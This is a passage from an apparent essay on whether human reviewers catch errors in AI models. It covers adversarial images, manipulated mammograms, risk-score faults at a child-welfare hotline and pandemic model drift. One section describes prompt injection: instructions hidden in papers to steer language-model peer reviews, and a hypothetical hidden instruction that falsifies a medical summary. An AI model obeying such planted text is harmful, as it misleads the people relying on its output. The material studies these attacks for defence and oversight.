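A digital photograph is a long list of numbers. A colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 of them, because each pixel has a value from 0 to 255 for red, green and blue. A perturbation δ is a list of changes, one for each number, that somebody adds to the picture x. The standard limit, as Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) explain in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, is that no number may change by more than a fixed amount ε:

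|δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i.

With ε = 2, each value changes by at most two steps out of 255. The altered picture x + δ is an adversarial example if it still shows the same thing but the model misclassifies it. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that the definition doesn't require the change to be invisible.

*Dissociable Neural Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Images* lists several explanations, including that networks behave almost linearly, which lets many tiny changes add up. Suppose a model computes a score for "dog" by multiplying each of the 196,608 numbers by a weight and adding the results. If every weight has a size of 0.001, changing one number by 2 moves the score by only 0.002, but changing them all by 2 so that each change pushes the score in the same direction moves it by 393.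 Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by less than 1. A model can therefore be unaffected by ordinary noise and still fail on equally faint noise designed to fool it. Real networks are not linear overall, but the ReLU networks that Hein and colleagues studied are linear within each region of inputs, so a similar build-up can happen there.

Veerabadran and colleagues cite another theory, in which networks rely on patterns that predict the right label but are unrelated to the object itself. People may be much less sensitive to such patterns.

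### Reading, noticing and overriding

Studies of people and adversarial inputs can ask three different questions:

- **Reading:** does the person still read the input correctly?
- **Noticing:** does the person notice that someone has altered it?
- **Overriding:** does the person override a model that misread it?

A driver who reads the stop sign correctly and brakes has overridden the software and corrected its error in that one case, perhaps without thinking about the sticker. To warn others of an attack on the system, the driver would also have to notice the sticker and suspect its purpose.

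Researchers often test whether people can still identify an altered input, then draw conclusions about whether they noticed the alteration. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) describes earlier work on altered handwritten digits, which concluded that people "cannot perceive the perturbation" because they kept naming the original digit. But someone can see specks on a 4 and still call it a 4, so their answer doesn't show whether they noticed the specks.

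People who read an input correctly will not always override the model. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, suggest that a radiologist may easily catch an attack that adds faint noise to a scan, because the model's wrong output won't match what the scan shows. Yet in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists read unaltered mammograms, and even the very experienced ones were right less than half the time after a wrong suggestion. *Position* (2025), a paper on attacks against human-AI teams, criticizes researchers for usually judging an attack only by whether it changes the model's prediction, which leaves out how people respond to that prediction.

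### Whether altered pictures mislead people

Elsayed and colleagues made pictures very hard to recognize by showing each for about 63 milliseconds, followed by flashing patterns. They asked 38 people to choose between two answers, such as cat and dog. They had altered some pictures so that ten neural networks mistook one animal for the other. The alterations, at ε = 32, were large enough for people to notice on the screen. For comparison, the researchers added the same alterations upside down to other pictures. Flipped alterations should degrade a picture about as much but hardly affect the networks.

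In the cat and dog task, 29 of 35 participants were less accurate on altered pictures than on clean ones, and 22 of 35 were less accurate than on the upside-down controls. Using what appear to be the same data, Veerabadran and colleagues estimate that across all three pairs of answers, the alterations raised error rates by 4 to 9 percentage points compared with the controls. When a picture showed neither of the two possible answers, so that either choice was a mistake, people were more likely than chance to choose the one the alteration favoured.

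According to Elsayed and colleagues, people without a time limit generally still identify pictures altered to fool a classifier correctly. When Veerabadran and colleagues removed the limit for 50 people, the error rate was 13.5% on altered pictures and 8.9% on controls. The researchers think the alterations may have covered up useful parts of the picture.

Veerabadran and colleagues also tested fainter alterations, with ε between 2 and 16 and no time limit. In one experiment, 389 people saw pairs of nearly identical pictures, such as two omelettes. One was altered so that neural networks would classify it as a cat, and the other so that they would classify it as a truck. When asked which picture looked more like a cat, people chose the one altered toward "cat" 52% of the time at ε = 2, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network not used to design the alterations did so 85.3% of the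 time.

This influence on people is real but hardly matters for a reviewer, who judges one picture rather than choosing between two. Participants who were asked what a single altered picture showed made few mistakes, even at ε = 16. The results are evidence against assuming that people and models make completely independent errors, but the overlap is small enough that a person who looks at the picture is still a useful check.

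### Guessing what the machine saw

Reviewers might be able to anticipate an attack if they could tell from an image how a machine would misclassify it. Zhou and Firestone tested whether people can do this in eight experiments, with groups of about 200 people or more. Some experiments used abstract patterns that a network had labelled with high confidence as familiar objects, and others used altered digits, photographs or three-dimensional objects. In most of the experiments, participants were told that a machine had given "surprising answers" to these images and had to guess those answers.

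Zhou and Firestone mainly reported how many participants agreed with the machine more often than chance. A reply, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020), instead calculated the average share of images on which people and the machine agreed. Agreement looks much weaker by that measure.

| Images and number of options | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
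| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abstract patterns, 2 labels | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns, 48 labels | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Altered digits, 9 digits | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| Altered photographs, 2 labels | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| Altered 3D objects, 2 labels | 83% | 60% | 50% |

With 48 labels and 48 images, a participant needed only two matches to count as above chance, and a single match received half credit. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that 45% of blindfolded participants would have counted as agreeing with the machine under this scoring.

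They then ran their own experiment with ten of the abstract patterns and four labels for each. When the wrong labels were random, people chose the machine's label 49.8% of the time. When the wrong labels shared some visible feature with the image, this fell to 28.5%, compared with 25% expected from guessing. For example, the machine classified a pattern containing a bright orange curve as a volcano. People could rule out many objects that look nothing like an orange curve, but they had little reason to prefer "volcano" to "table lamp". For another set of images, which looked like television static, people agreed with the machine no more often than chance.

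Dujmović and colleagues make a good case that people mostly use superficial clues, but their dispute with Zhou and Firestone is about how similar human and machine vision are. Neither set of experiments tests the work a reviewer does. Zhou and Firestone told participants that the machine's answers were surprising, so participants didn't have to notice that anything was wrong. They also didn't decide whether to accept an answer. Seeing why a machine said "bagel" might make a reviewer more willing to believe it.

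Zhou and Firestone also point out that the faintest alterations often stop working when someone rotates or rescales the picture, so attacks on a camera in the street tend to need a visible pattern. A driver therefore has some chance of noticing one, but a clerk who reviews uploaded files has less, because the file can reach the model exactly as the attacker made it.

### Radiologists and manipulated mammograms

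Zhou, Zuley and colleagues directly studied whether experts notice altered images. They trained a model to detect breast cancer in mammograms, and other networks to insert cancerous tissue into normal images or remove it from images with cancer. The alterations reversed the detection model's diagnosis for 69.1% of the 363 images it had classified correctly.

Five breast-imaging specialists looked at 436 mammograms, half of them altered, and marked each one as real, not real or unsure. They then studied 100 examples, each showing a real image, its altered version and the difference between the two, before judging 440 new images.

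| Years of experience | Altered images recognised: before training | after | Real images recognised: before training | after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 13 | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 12 | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 7 | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| Less than 1 | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

The share of altered images that a reader detects means little without the share of real images that the reader wrongly flags as altered. The least experienced reader flagged 44% of the altered images but also 39% of the real ones, which is close to guessing. The reader with seven years of experience was clearly the best, ahead of readers with more, so extra experience did not reliably help. The two slowest readers were the least accurate overall, so taking more time did not reliably help either. Training helped two readers detect more altered images, but one of them also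 began to flag many more real ones.

Zhou and colleagues think hospitals could tolerate some false alarms in exchange for catching attacks. Whether they could depends on how common attacks are. If attackers altered one mammogram in a thousand, the best reader would flag about 0.7 altered and 60 unaltered images per thousand, so roughly 99% of the flags would be false. The low-prevalence effect would probably make readers flag fewer images of both kinds.

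Faint noise leaves a picture's content intact, so a radiologist who reads the picture correctly has a reason to disagree with the model. But if someone paints in a convincing tumour, the model may be right about the image and wrong about the patient, and a radiologist who reads the image well will agree with the model. To catch the error, the radiologist needs either to notice the alteration or to have other evidence, such as an earlier scan.

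The participants had no patient histories or earlier scans, so radiologists might detect more of these attacks in practice. But the participants knew they were looking for images that weren't real. They also did not diagnose anyone or see the model's output, so the study can't show how often they would have overridden it.

### Whether people override a fooled model

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, came closer to testing this. Their 320 lay participants saw a picture, an AI's label for it and the AI's confidence, and decided whether the label was right. One task covered a wide range of objects and animals, and the other covered dog breeds. For each task, the researchers prepared 150 pictures the AI had labelled correctly, 150 it had mislabelled, and 150 they had altered to make the AI mislabel them.

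Across altered and unaltered pictures, participants who saw only the label and the confidence were right 72.4% of the time in the general task and 61.7% of the time with dog breeds. If participants saw all three kinds of picture equally often, someone who rejected every label would have been right 67% of the time, which is better than the participants did with dog breeds. Most of them presumably didn't know enough about the breeds to tell when a label was wrong. To override a fooled model, a person must therefore be able to do the task as well as not be fooled by the attack.

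Explanations did not help with dog breeds. Showing people similar pictures from the training data lowered their accuracy to 57.2%. One kind of heatmap, which marks the parts of the picture that influenced the AI's output, lowered it to 56.7%.

This experiment favoured overriding, since participants had to check every label and wrong labels were common. *Position* warns that attacks can also make people override too often, because obvious mistakes may lead them to stop using a system that is normally accurate. In the break-even formula, such an attack would raise c. The paper bases this warning on general findings about trust, not on an experiment with attacks.

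### Altered text

People have more chances to notice alterations in text, because these usually have to change letters or words. In the user study for *TextBugger* (2018), people judged whether film reviews were positive and whether comments were toxic. They still gave the original answer for 94.9% of the altered texts, all of which had fooled a classifier. But they found only 30.1% of the errors the researchers had added, compared with 38.0% of the errors already there. Even if people notice an added typo, it is weak evidence of an attack when genuine texts have typos too.

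*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) proposed measuring suspicion separately, by mixing real and altered texts and asking people which ones a computer had changed. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) reports such a test for attacks that replace words. People suspected 60.3% of the altered texts and 21.4% of the originals, though they had been asked to look for changes. They found 45.3% of the changed words in the texts they suspected.

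### Instructions hidden in documents

The problem is more serious with language models, because a document can contain instructions that a model reads but a person doesn't see. *PhantomLint* (2025), a paper on detecting such instructions, compares them to adversarial examples because the document looks unchanged to people but the model may process it very differently.

The best recent evidence on whether people notice comes from scientific peer review. In 2026, the organisers of the machine-learning conference ICML hid instructions in every submitted paper, telling any language model that read it to include two particular phrases in its review. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that this caught 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by people who had agreed not to use language models. These reviewers presumably didn't notice the instruction in the paper or recognise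 the purpose of the phrases in the reviews they submitted.

This doesn't give a detection rate, because reviewers who noticed the phrases could delete them and avoid being caught. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports an anonymous survey in which 22.5% of the reviewers barred from using a language model said they had used one anyway. That is far more than the 1% of reviews that the organisers caught, but many of the reviewers who admitted using a model may never have given it the paper, or may have rewritten its output. ICML says the method may catch only the most careless copying.

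Some people do notice. The Scientist's *A Trap for AI Use in Peer Reviews Sparks Controversy* (2026) describes two reviewers who found similar instructions at another machine-learning conference, NeurIPS. Sara Atito spotted the same instruction in all four papers she reviewed. Sören Auer sometimes converts papers to another file format, which made some of the instructions visible. He assumed that the first paper's authors had planted them and rejected it, but withdrew the rejection after finding instructions in a second paper and seeing other researchers discuss them. One paper was enough for him to notice the alteration, but he needed more evidence to work out who was responsible. These two examples don't show how often reviewers notice, since those who saw nothing had nothing to report.

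Instructions that authors hide in their papers to get a good review are closer to a real attack. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reports that Nick Brown, who investigates scientific misconduct, found one in a figure in a preprint by searching the file for the word "Ignore". It was difficult to see with the naked eye. The journal version of that paper doesn't contain the instruction, but another paper, published in *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering*, did contain one, and the publisher has since retracted that paper. Brown was already looking for hidden instructions, which an ordinary reader has little reason to do.

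### When the reviewer sees only a summary

Reviewers who read the paper can form their own opinion of it even if they don't notice an instruction hidden there for a model, because the visible text is intact. They lose this protection if they see only what the model wrote.

Suppose an insurance clerk decides claims using only a language model's summaries of medical reports. One report describes years of back trouble, but a hidden instruction in it leads the model to write that the claimant has no earlier back problems. An honest report about a healthy person would produce the same summary, so even a careful, experienced clerk couldn't tell the two cases apart. If the clerk also had the report, they could read about the back trouble and correct the summary without suspecting an attack.

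A clerk who sees only the summary can still catch a claim that contradicts itself or something the clerk knows from elsewhere, such as a phone call with the claimant. But the clerk loses the main advantage people have over a model under attack, which is that people read the input differently. The staff at Three Mile Island were in the same position when they had to rely on an instrument that showed an open valve as closed.

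Access to the original is not enough if people seldom open it. The ICML reviewers had the papers, but some still submitted text written by a model. If a clerk opens one report in ten and always corrects the summary after opening one, d is only about 0.1 for attacks that leave no trace in the summary.

Unlike a new disease or a faulty thermometer, an attacker can adapt to the reviewer. If the clerk reads every report, a hidden instruction is no longer enough, and the attacker has to falsify the visible text, just as the researchers falsified the mammograms. The clerk then stops most of the easy attacks, but those that remain will be the ones people are worst at noticing. The d measured on known attacks is therefore likely to be too high for the next one.

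## Deployed tools that gave wrong scores while people were checking them

Software faults can mislead reviewers just as attackers can. For about two and a half years, a fault at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, often produced wrong risk scores while trained staff were using them to decide which families to investigate. De-Arteaga and colleagues later compared the scores staff had seen with the scores they should have seen. They note that such faults are common but organisations seldom disclose them, so researchers have few other chances to study how people respond to a faulty model at work.

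### How the hotline used the score

Call screeners at the hotline take reports from teachers, neighbours and others worried about a child. The county must investigate reports of abuse or severe neglect. For other reports, such as truancy or a parent's drug use, the screener recommends whether to investigate and a supervisor decides. The screener questions the caller and looks the family up in county records, including earlier child-welfare cases, criminal history and use of mental-health services. According to Hornby Zeller Associates' *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018), gathering this information and writing it up took 25 to 35 minutes on average before the county had a risk score.

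The county introduced the score in August 2016 to condense the records into one number. One model estimates the probability that a child will be placed in care outside the home, and another estimates the probability that the child will be reported again. The tool converts each probability to a whole number from 1 to 20 and shows the screener only the highest number that either model gives to any child in the report.

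If any child's score for out-of-home care is 18 or more, the tool also labels the report a "mandatory screen-in", which means the county should investigate, though a supervisor can approve a decision not to. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), staff followed the label in 61% of cases between December 2016 and November 2018.

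### How wrong the scores were

When the tool looked up a family, some of its database queries wrongly returned zero. The model could therefore score a parent with several criminal cases as if they had none. The records themselves were unaffected, and screeners could still open them.

De-Arteaga and colleagues obtained scores recalculated from corrected data for reports made between August 2016 and December 2017. A recalculated score is what the model would have produced with the right inputs, but it could still be a wrong prediction of what happened to the child. Some differences between the original and recalculated scores had nothing to do with the fault. For example, staff might have named one adult as the suspected perpetrator during the call and another later.

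In a 2022 follow-up, De-Arteaga and colleagues published counts for 10,946 reports in which staff had a choice about investigating.

| Score shown to the screener | Reports | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lower than the recalculated score | 5,836 | 53% |
| Same as the recalculated score | 2,458 | 22% |
| Higher than the recalculated score | 2,652 | 24% |

Only 10% of cases were off by more than five points, but small errors near the threshold of 18 were enough to remove most of the mandatory labels. Of the 2,849 reports that should have displayed the label, only 891 did, and 41 other reports displayed it by mistake.

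### What the screeners did

Screeners were not simply following the score, because they investigated reports with the same shown score more often when that score was too low. Among reports with a shown score between 11 and 15, the 2020 paper found that they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the others. They also investigated around 30% of the reports with the lowest shown scores, but very few of those with the lowest recalculated scores.

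Their extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile. After an investigation, a social worker decides whether to open a case and offer services to the family. In the same 11 to 15 bracket, more than half of the investigated reports whose scores were too low led to services, compared with 15% of the others. The investigators never saw the score, so it can't have influenced this result directly.

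Screeners did much less about scores that were too high. They investigated these reports about as often as reports correctly given the same score, except in the highest bracket, where they investigated them less often. They investigated 66% of all reports with a mandatory label but 57% of those given the label by mistake. De-Arteaga and colleagues took this as a sign that staff were more likely to override a mistaken label than a correct one.

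This last comparison is weak evidence because so few labels were false. If the 57% comes from about 41 reports, as the counts in the follow-up suggest, its 95% confidence interval extends about 15 percentage points in each direction and easily includes 66%. It would be more useful to compare the falsely labeled reports with similar reports that had no label, which is necessary to find out whether the false labels misled anyone.

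The follow-up made that comparison and found that staff investigated reports with a false label more often than similar reports without one (p = 0.02, not significant at the paper's strict threshold of 0.01). These investigations led to services less often. De-Arteaga and colleagues now described "a slight tendency of automation bias" where the label appeared, but still found strong evidence that staff compensated for scores that were too low.

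### Correcting the score or ignoring it

These results could arise even if no screener recognised a wrong score. Suppose a screener never looked at the score and decided from the phone call and the records alone. Among reports with a shown score between 11 and 15, those with higher true scores tend to describe more dangerous situations, so she would investigate more of them. In the data, she would appear to be correcting the tool's errors.

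The mandatory labels fit this explanation quite well. In the follow-up, staff investigated about 77% of the reports that should have had the label, whether or not it appeared. The label therefore seems to have helped little when it appeared, and its absence did little harm. In the break-even formula, reviewers like these have a high d (the share of a failure's added errors that they reverse) because they rely little on the label.

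Staff also overrode many correct labels, meaning labels that a working tool would also have displayed. If they investigated 77% of the 891 reports with correct labels, they overrode about 205. Even if they also overrode all 41 false labels, five in six of their overrides were of correct ones. Some of these overrides were probably sensible, since screeners had information about the family that wasn't available to the model, and the county could not investigate everyone. But if staff had mainly been catching errors, they would have overridden far fewer correct labels. Peters and Scharlau's participants similarly reversed many of an AI's errors without clearly changing how they used its advice.

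Caseworkers elsewhere also seem to give risk scores little weight. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in Douglas County, Colorado. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle, and they were unlikely to change a decision to match the score. They did not object in principle to using an algorithm. If screeners in Allegheny County behaved the same way, they would have relied on the score least in the bracket from 11 to 15, so the difference between 60% and 30% there is weak evidence about their ability to spot a wrong score.

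However, the screeners do not seem to have ignored the tool completely. Before the county introduced it, staff investigated 65% of the reports that would have received the mandatory label, and afterwards they investigated 77%. De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute this rise to the tool, and wrote in 2020 that policy did not appear to have changed around that time. But the Allegheny County Department of Human Services lists several changes that came with the tool. For instance, screeners began to recommend decisions instead of only collecting information, and home visits before a decision were now mandatory only for families with a child under four, instead of under seven. These changes may account for part of the rise.

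Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, estimated how much more often staff investigated a report when the score they saw was one point higher and the other recorded details were the same. The difference was 0.6 percentage points while the fault lasted and 1.9 after the county fixed it in February 2019.

The imaginary screener who never looks at the score would produce the same change once the score worked, because a correct score agrees better with the records she reads. The change therefore does not show that staff trusted the score more. The county had also replaced the first version of the tool in December 2018, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019). The new version predicted a different outcome and presented the result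 differently, so the fault was not the only difference between the two periods.

### Why the size of the correction is uncertain

The fault could remove more information about families with a long history in the county's records, because a wrong zero changes a score only if the true value isn't zero. Scores that were too low may therefore have been concentrated among families who worried screeners for reasons other than the score.

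In the follow-up, the odds that staff investigated a report were about 1.7 times as high when the shown score was too low as when it was correct, among reports that were alike in their recalculated score, type of allegation and some other respects. Perfect correction of the errors can't explain this difference, because a screener who corrected them perfectly would treat a report with a recalculated score of 16 the same whether the screen showed 12 or 16. The reports with scores that were too low must have been more serious in ways that the recalculated score misses, which fits with the higher share that led to services.

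Cheng and Chouldechova's results also suggest that the raw figures overstate how much staff corrected for wrong scores. Among reports with the same displayed score, staff investigated those whose score was too low 27 percentage points more often than those whose score was correct. The difference shrank to 12 points when Cheng and Chouldechova controlled for the month, the supervisor and details such as the type of allegation and the ages of the people involved. The true effect could be larger than 12 points, because screeners may use these same details to recognize that a score is too low.

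A screener who overrides a wrong score helps a child in danger equally whether she noticed the error or had formed her own opinion. The difference matters to the county, because staff who rely little on the score lose most of its benefit when it is correct. The case for human review is therefore much stronger if reviewers follow good scores and reject bad ones than if they treat both the same. The Allegheny data cannot clearly show which of these the screeners did.

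### Errors that reviewers let through

Cheng and Chouldechova found that, after the same adjustments, staff investigated 12 percentage points more of the reports whose scores were too low but only 4 points fewer of those whose scores were too high. If screeners had ignored the scores, the two differences should have been similar in size, so scores that were too high seem to have had some influence.

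Cheng and Chouldechova call these errors "sticky" and suggest they may be harder to identify. In a laboratory study they cite, people tended to move their predictions towards a machine's advice. Cheng and Chouldechova also think staff may worry more about missing a child in danger than about investigating a family unnecessarily. If so, a high score gives a cautious screener who already prefers to investigate another reason to do so.

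The evidence available to a screener may matter too. When a score is too low because of a wrong zero, the records contain something that contradicts it, such as an earlier court case, but a screener can catch a score that is too high only by noticing that nothing in the records explains it.

Judges in Maryland let through the opposite kind of error. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a 2012 study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl of cases in which people had miscalculated the sentence the state's guidelines recommended. For violent offences, judges tended to follow recommendations that were too low but discounted those that were too high, so the mistakes made sentences for these offences more lenient overall.

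The judges and the screeners may both have been most willing to accept errors in the direction they already favoured. That would explain why judges accepted scores that were wrongly lenient and screeners accepted scores that were wrongly alarming, though two cases are not enough to establish it. If it is right, a single value of d is misleading even for one group of reviewers and one fault. The hotline's screeners would have a high d for errors that understate danger and a low d for errors that exaggerate it. An institution would then need to know which kind of error it fears more before relying on its reviewers.

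### Whether experience made the difference

De-Arteaga and colleagues thought it helped that hotline staff could see the original records and that many of them had made the same decisions for years without a score. If that experience is essential, the protection will disappear as experienced staff retire.

Cheng and Chouldechova tested this by dividing 76 screeners into three groups. Eleven senior screeners had worked at the hotline both before and after the county introduced the tool, 16 junior screeners had started afterwards, and 49 were temporary staff or had handled few reports. The table covers reports without a mandatory label. It shows how much more often each group's reports led to an investigation when the score was too low than when it was correct, after adjusting for the details of the report.

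| Group | Additional investigations when the score was too low |
| --- | --- |
| Senior screeners | 13.8 points |
| Junior screeners | 14.8 points |
| Temporary and occasional staff | 14.0 points |

These differences are far too small to be statistically significant. Junior screeners followed the score slightly more closely in general. With each extra point on the score, investigations rose by 1.1 percentage points among junior screeners and 0.8 among senior ones. But junior screeners were not noticeably worse at compensating for the fault.

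This is encouraging for institutions whose newer staff have never worked without a model, but the evidence is limited. The data record the final decision, which a supervisor had approved, so experienced supervisors may have corrected junior screeners' mistakes. The junior screeners also worked alongside senior colleagues. The comparison ends in July 2018, when the tool was only two years old, and after twenty years a hotline might have no one left who remembers how to decide without a score.

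The similarity between the groups suggests that access to the original records mattered more than experience. But every group had that access, so the data can't show what would have happened without it. Without the records, screeners could have compared the score only with the phone call.

### Why the fault lasted so long

The screeners apparently did not report a fault in the tool itself, whatever they did in individual cases. Cheng and Chouldechova write that the fault lasted until February 2019 and that screeners "were not aware of the issue". The published accounts don't identify who discovered it or how, and the follow-up says only that "the county discovered" it. De-Arteaga and colleagues also write that staff might have detected the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs, which implies that staff did not detect it.

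Screeners had noticed that some scores looked wrong. Hornby Zeller Associates, a consulting firm that evaluated the tool's introduction, surveyed 18 screeners in spring 2017. A score occasionally seemed inaccurate to 72% of them, and another 11% said this happened a moderate amount of the time. Only half were confident the tool could assess risk accurately.

But the screeners had another explanation for the odd scores. They believed the tool could not take into account a family's circumstances, such as services that were already helping. This criticism was reasonable, and it would also apply to a tool that worked as designed. Before the tool arrived, several screeners had also said that the county's records contained outdated information, such as an old address. So a screener who saw a score that didn't fit the family had at least two reasons to blame something other than a fault.

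The caseworkers in Douglas County explained disagreements in much the same way. According to Eiermann and colleagues, they said the algorithm overemphasised a family's history and particular risk factors, and lacked context. Each explanation may be correct in a given case. But someone who can explain every disagreement by the model's known limits has no reason to report any of them. The knowledge that helps reviewers override a model can therefore also stop them from realising it is broken.

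After the survey, Hornby Zeller Associates recommended that the county build support for the tool among staff, because fewer than half of the screeners thought it benefited their work. The screeners had more reason to doubt the tool than anyone realised at the time, since only 22% of the scores in the follow-up were exactly right. If the county had persuaded them to rely more on the score, the fault would probably have done more harm.

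The evidence was much clearer across many reports than in any one of them. In the follow-up, 26% of the reports should have had a mandatory label but only 8.5% displayed one. By the same calculation as for the sepsis alerts, someone who knew that the share should be 26% would have needed only about 30 reports to detect the shortfall. The screeners had no reason to know the correct share. In the published data, the affected period starts with the tool's introduction, so the staff had apparently never seen the tool display the right share of labels. The Michigan nurses, by contrast, could compare the surge in sepsis alerts with the ordinary weeks before it.

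The nurses also had a stronger reason to complain than the screeners, because every extra alert gave them more work, while a missing mandatory label gave the screeners none. Reviewers are probably more likely to report faults that inconvenience them, which would make a model that fails to raise necessary alarms harder to detect than one that raises too many.

A formal evaluation of the tool did not solve this problem either. The county commissioned researchers at Stanford University to compare about 31,000 children from before the tool's introduction with about 34,000 from December 2016 to May 2018. The tool was faulty throughout the later period, yet a larger share of the investigated children turned out to need help. This suggests that, by this measure, screeners did no worse with the faulty tool than without it. Such a comparison can show that a new procedure is better than the old one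 even while the software is working far below its intended standard.

Even an analysis of overrides might have misled the county. Among reports with the same shown score, Cheng and Chouldechova found that staff investigated those about Black children 3.5 percentage points more often than those about White children. The difference fell to 0.2 points once they accounted for the errors in the scores. The fault had made scores too high more often for White children than for Black children, so reports with the same shown score did not carry the same risk. An auditor who saw only the shown scores and the decisions could easily have blamed the screeners for the gap, and might have told them to follow the score more closely.

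## COVID-19 as a test of human intervention on outdated models

The fault in Allegheny County affected a single tool, and nobody reported it for years. COVID-19 was a much more visible shift that disrupted many models in hospitals, shops and financial markets within a few weeks of 2020. Because everyone knew when it began, it serves as a natural experiment, an event researchers didn't arrange but can use to compare the same model before and after a sudden change.

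As a test of human review, the pandemic lacks a control group. To measure what reviewers contribute, we would want to compare two sets of similar hospitals with the same model, one where nurses could object to its output and one that acted on it automatically. Comparing a model before and after the pandemic began shows how much it changed, but not how many errors people prevented.

Reviewers' working conditions changed at the same time as the data. Nurses had sicker patients and an unfamiliar disease, so overload could explain why they missed a model's errors or, equally, why they complained about its alerts. In some fields, the outcomes needed to check decisions were also missing. A bank that let customers postpone loan repayments could not learn for months who would have defaulted, so it could not evaluate its credit model or the loan officers who overruled it.

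### The sepsis alerts at Michigan

The sepsis alerts that the University of Michigan paused in April 2020 came from the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used commercial score. Wong and colleagues tracked the score at 24 hospitals in four health systems, based in Ann Arbor, New York, Boston and St Louis. The table shows the totals across all 24, counted from the week of the first COVID-19 case.

| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
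| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| First case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Four weeks after | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

At first, the share of patients with an alert rose mainly because the hospitals were emptying. If none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, their absence alone would have raised the share from 9% to 14% by the third week (953 alerts among 6,634 patients). The rest of the rise, from 14% to 21%, came from 410 additional alerts a day.

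Michigan paused its alerts between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission. Across the 24 hospitals, that was the first week when alerts were far above normal. If Michigan followed the same pattern, its nurses complained and the hospital acted within a week or two of the increase, which is a very quick system-level response.

It is less clear what the nurses had detected, because a complaint about too many alerts fits several explanations. The additional alerts may have been wrong, or they may have correctly identified patients who were deteriorating. Wong and colleagues point out that more than a quarter of hospitalised patients in the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died. An alert could also have been accurate but useless, because many hospitals designed their response to sepsis alerts for bacterial infections. And a nurse may not have time to act on every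 alert, even if all of them are useful.

A rough calculation suggests that nurses noticed the number of alerts rather than a fall in the alerts' accuracy. Suppose the Epic score, like the sepsis score described in the first section, normally gave six false alerts for every true one. Then about 136 of the original 953 daily alerts were true. If all 410 additional alerts were false, the ratio rose to nine to one. By the formula used for the doubled error rate, a nurse would need to know the outcomes of about 370 alerts to detect that change. A nurse with five patients would see about one alert a day, so this would take about a year. But the same nurse would easily notice alerts coming more than twice as often as before.

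But nurses had other evidence. If a patient had tested positive for COVID-19, the nurse could already explain the fever and see that the alert added little. A positive test, like the professor's broken leg, is the kind of fact that justifies overriding a formula. The nurses may well have noticed both the number of alerts and how little many of them added, but neither published account of the pause describes the complaints in enough detail to tell.

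*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* states more firmly that the model had failed. It calls the alerting "spurious" but gives no accuracy figures. One of its authors chairs the committee that switched the model off, so this is partly a judgement on the committee's own decision. Karandeep Singh, its only Michigan-based author, also worked on the study by Wong and colleagues, which states that it did not evaluate accuracy.

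The distinction may not have mattered much to the hospital. According to Wong and colleagues, nobody had shown that sepsis warning systems reliably improve patients' outcomes, so pausing one to give overstretched nurses more time was reasonable even if the alerts were accurate. The distinction matters more to the argument about human review, because nurses who react to workload will also complain about an accurate model in a busy month, and they may stay as silent as the screeners in Allegheny County when a model misses cases.

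Wong and colleagues don't report whether the other three health systems paused their alerts or whether nurses there complained, so we can't tell from their study how often staff raise an alarm. They counted alerts by applying the same threshold everywhere, with at most one alert per patient per day, so their figures may not match what nurses saw on their screens. The share of patients with alerts generally rose at the larger hospitals and varied more at the smaller ones. If Michigan was the only one of the four systems where staff raised an alarm, the rate would be one in four, close to the one in five assumed in the break-even example. The rate would be higher if staff at any of the other three also did so.

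The accounts also don't report how well staff recognised sepsis once the alerts were off. The Michigan pause is therefore good evidence that reviewers can quickly flag a problem with a model, but it provides no evidence about how well staff cope without it.

### How far a surgical model drifted

People know about the Michigan alerts because nurses complained, so they may not be typical of how much models changed. Kagerbauer, Ulm and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift*, avoided this bias by testing their own models on old records. They fitted 269 models to data from 102,666 operations performed at a Munich hospital between 2014 and 2019. The models predicted whether a patient would die in hospital, using information available before surgery. They then tested the models on 4,802 patients from January to March 2020 and 2,251 from April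 and May, during the first wave.

The models' average AUROC, which measures how well they rank patients by risk, fell modestly, from 0.92 to 0.87.

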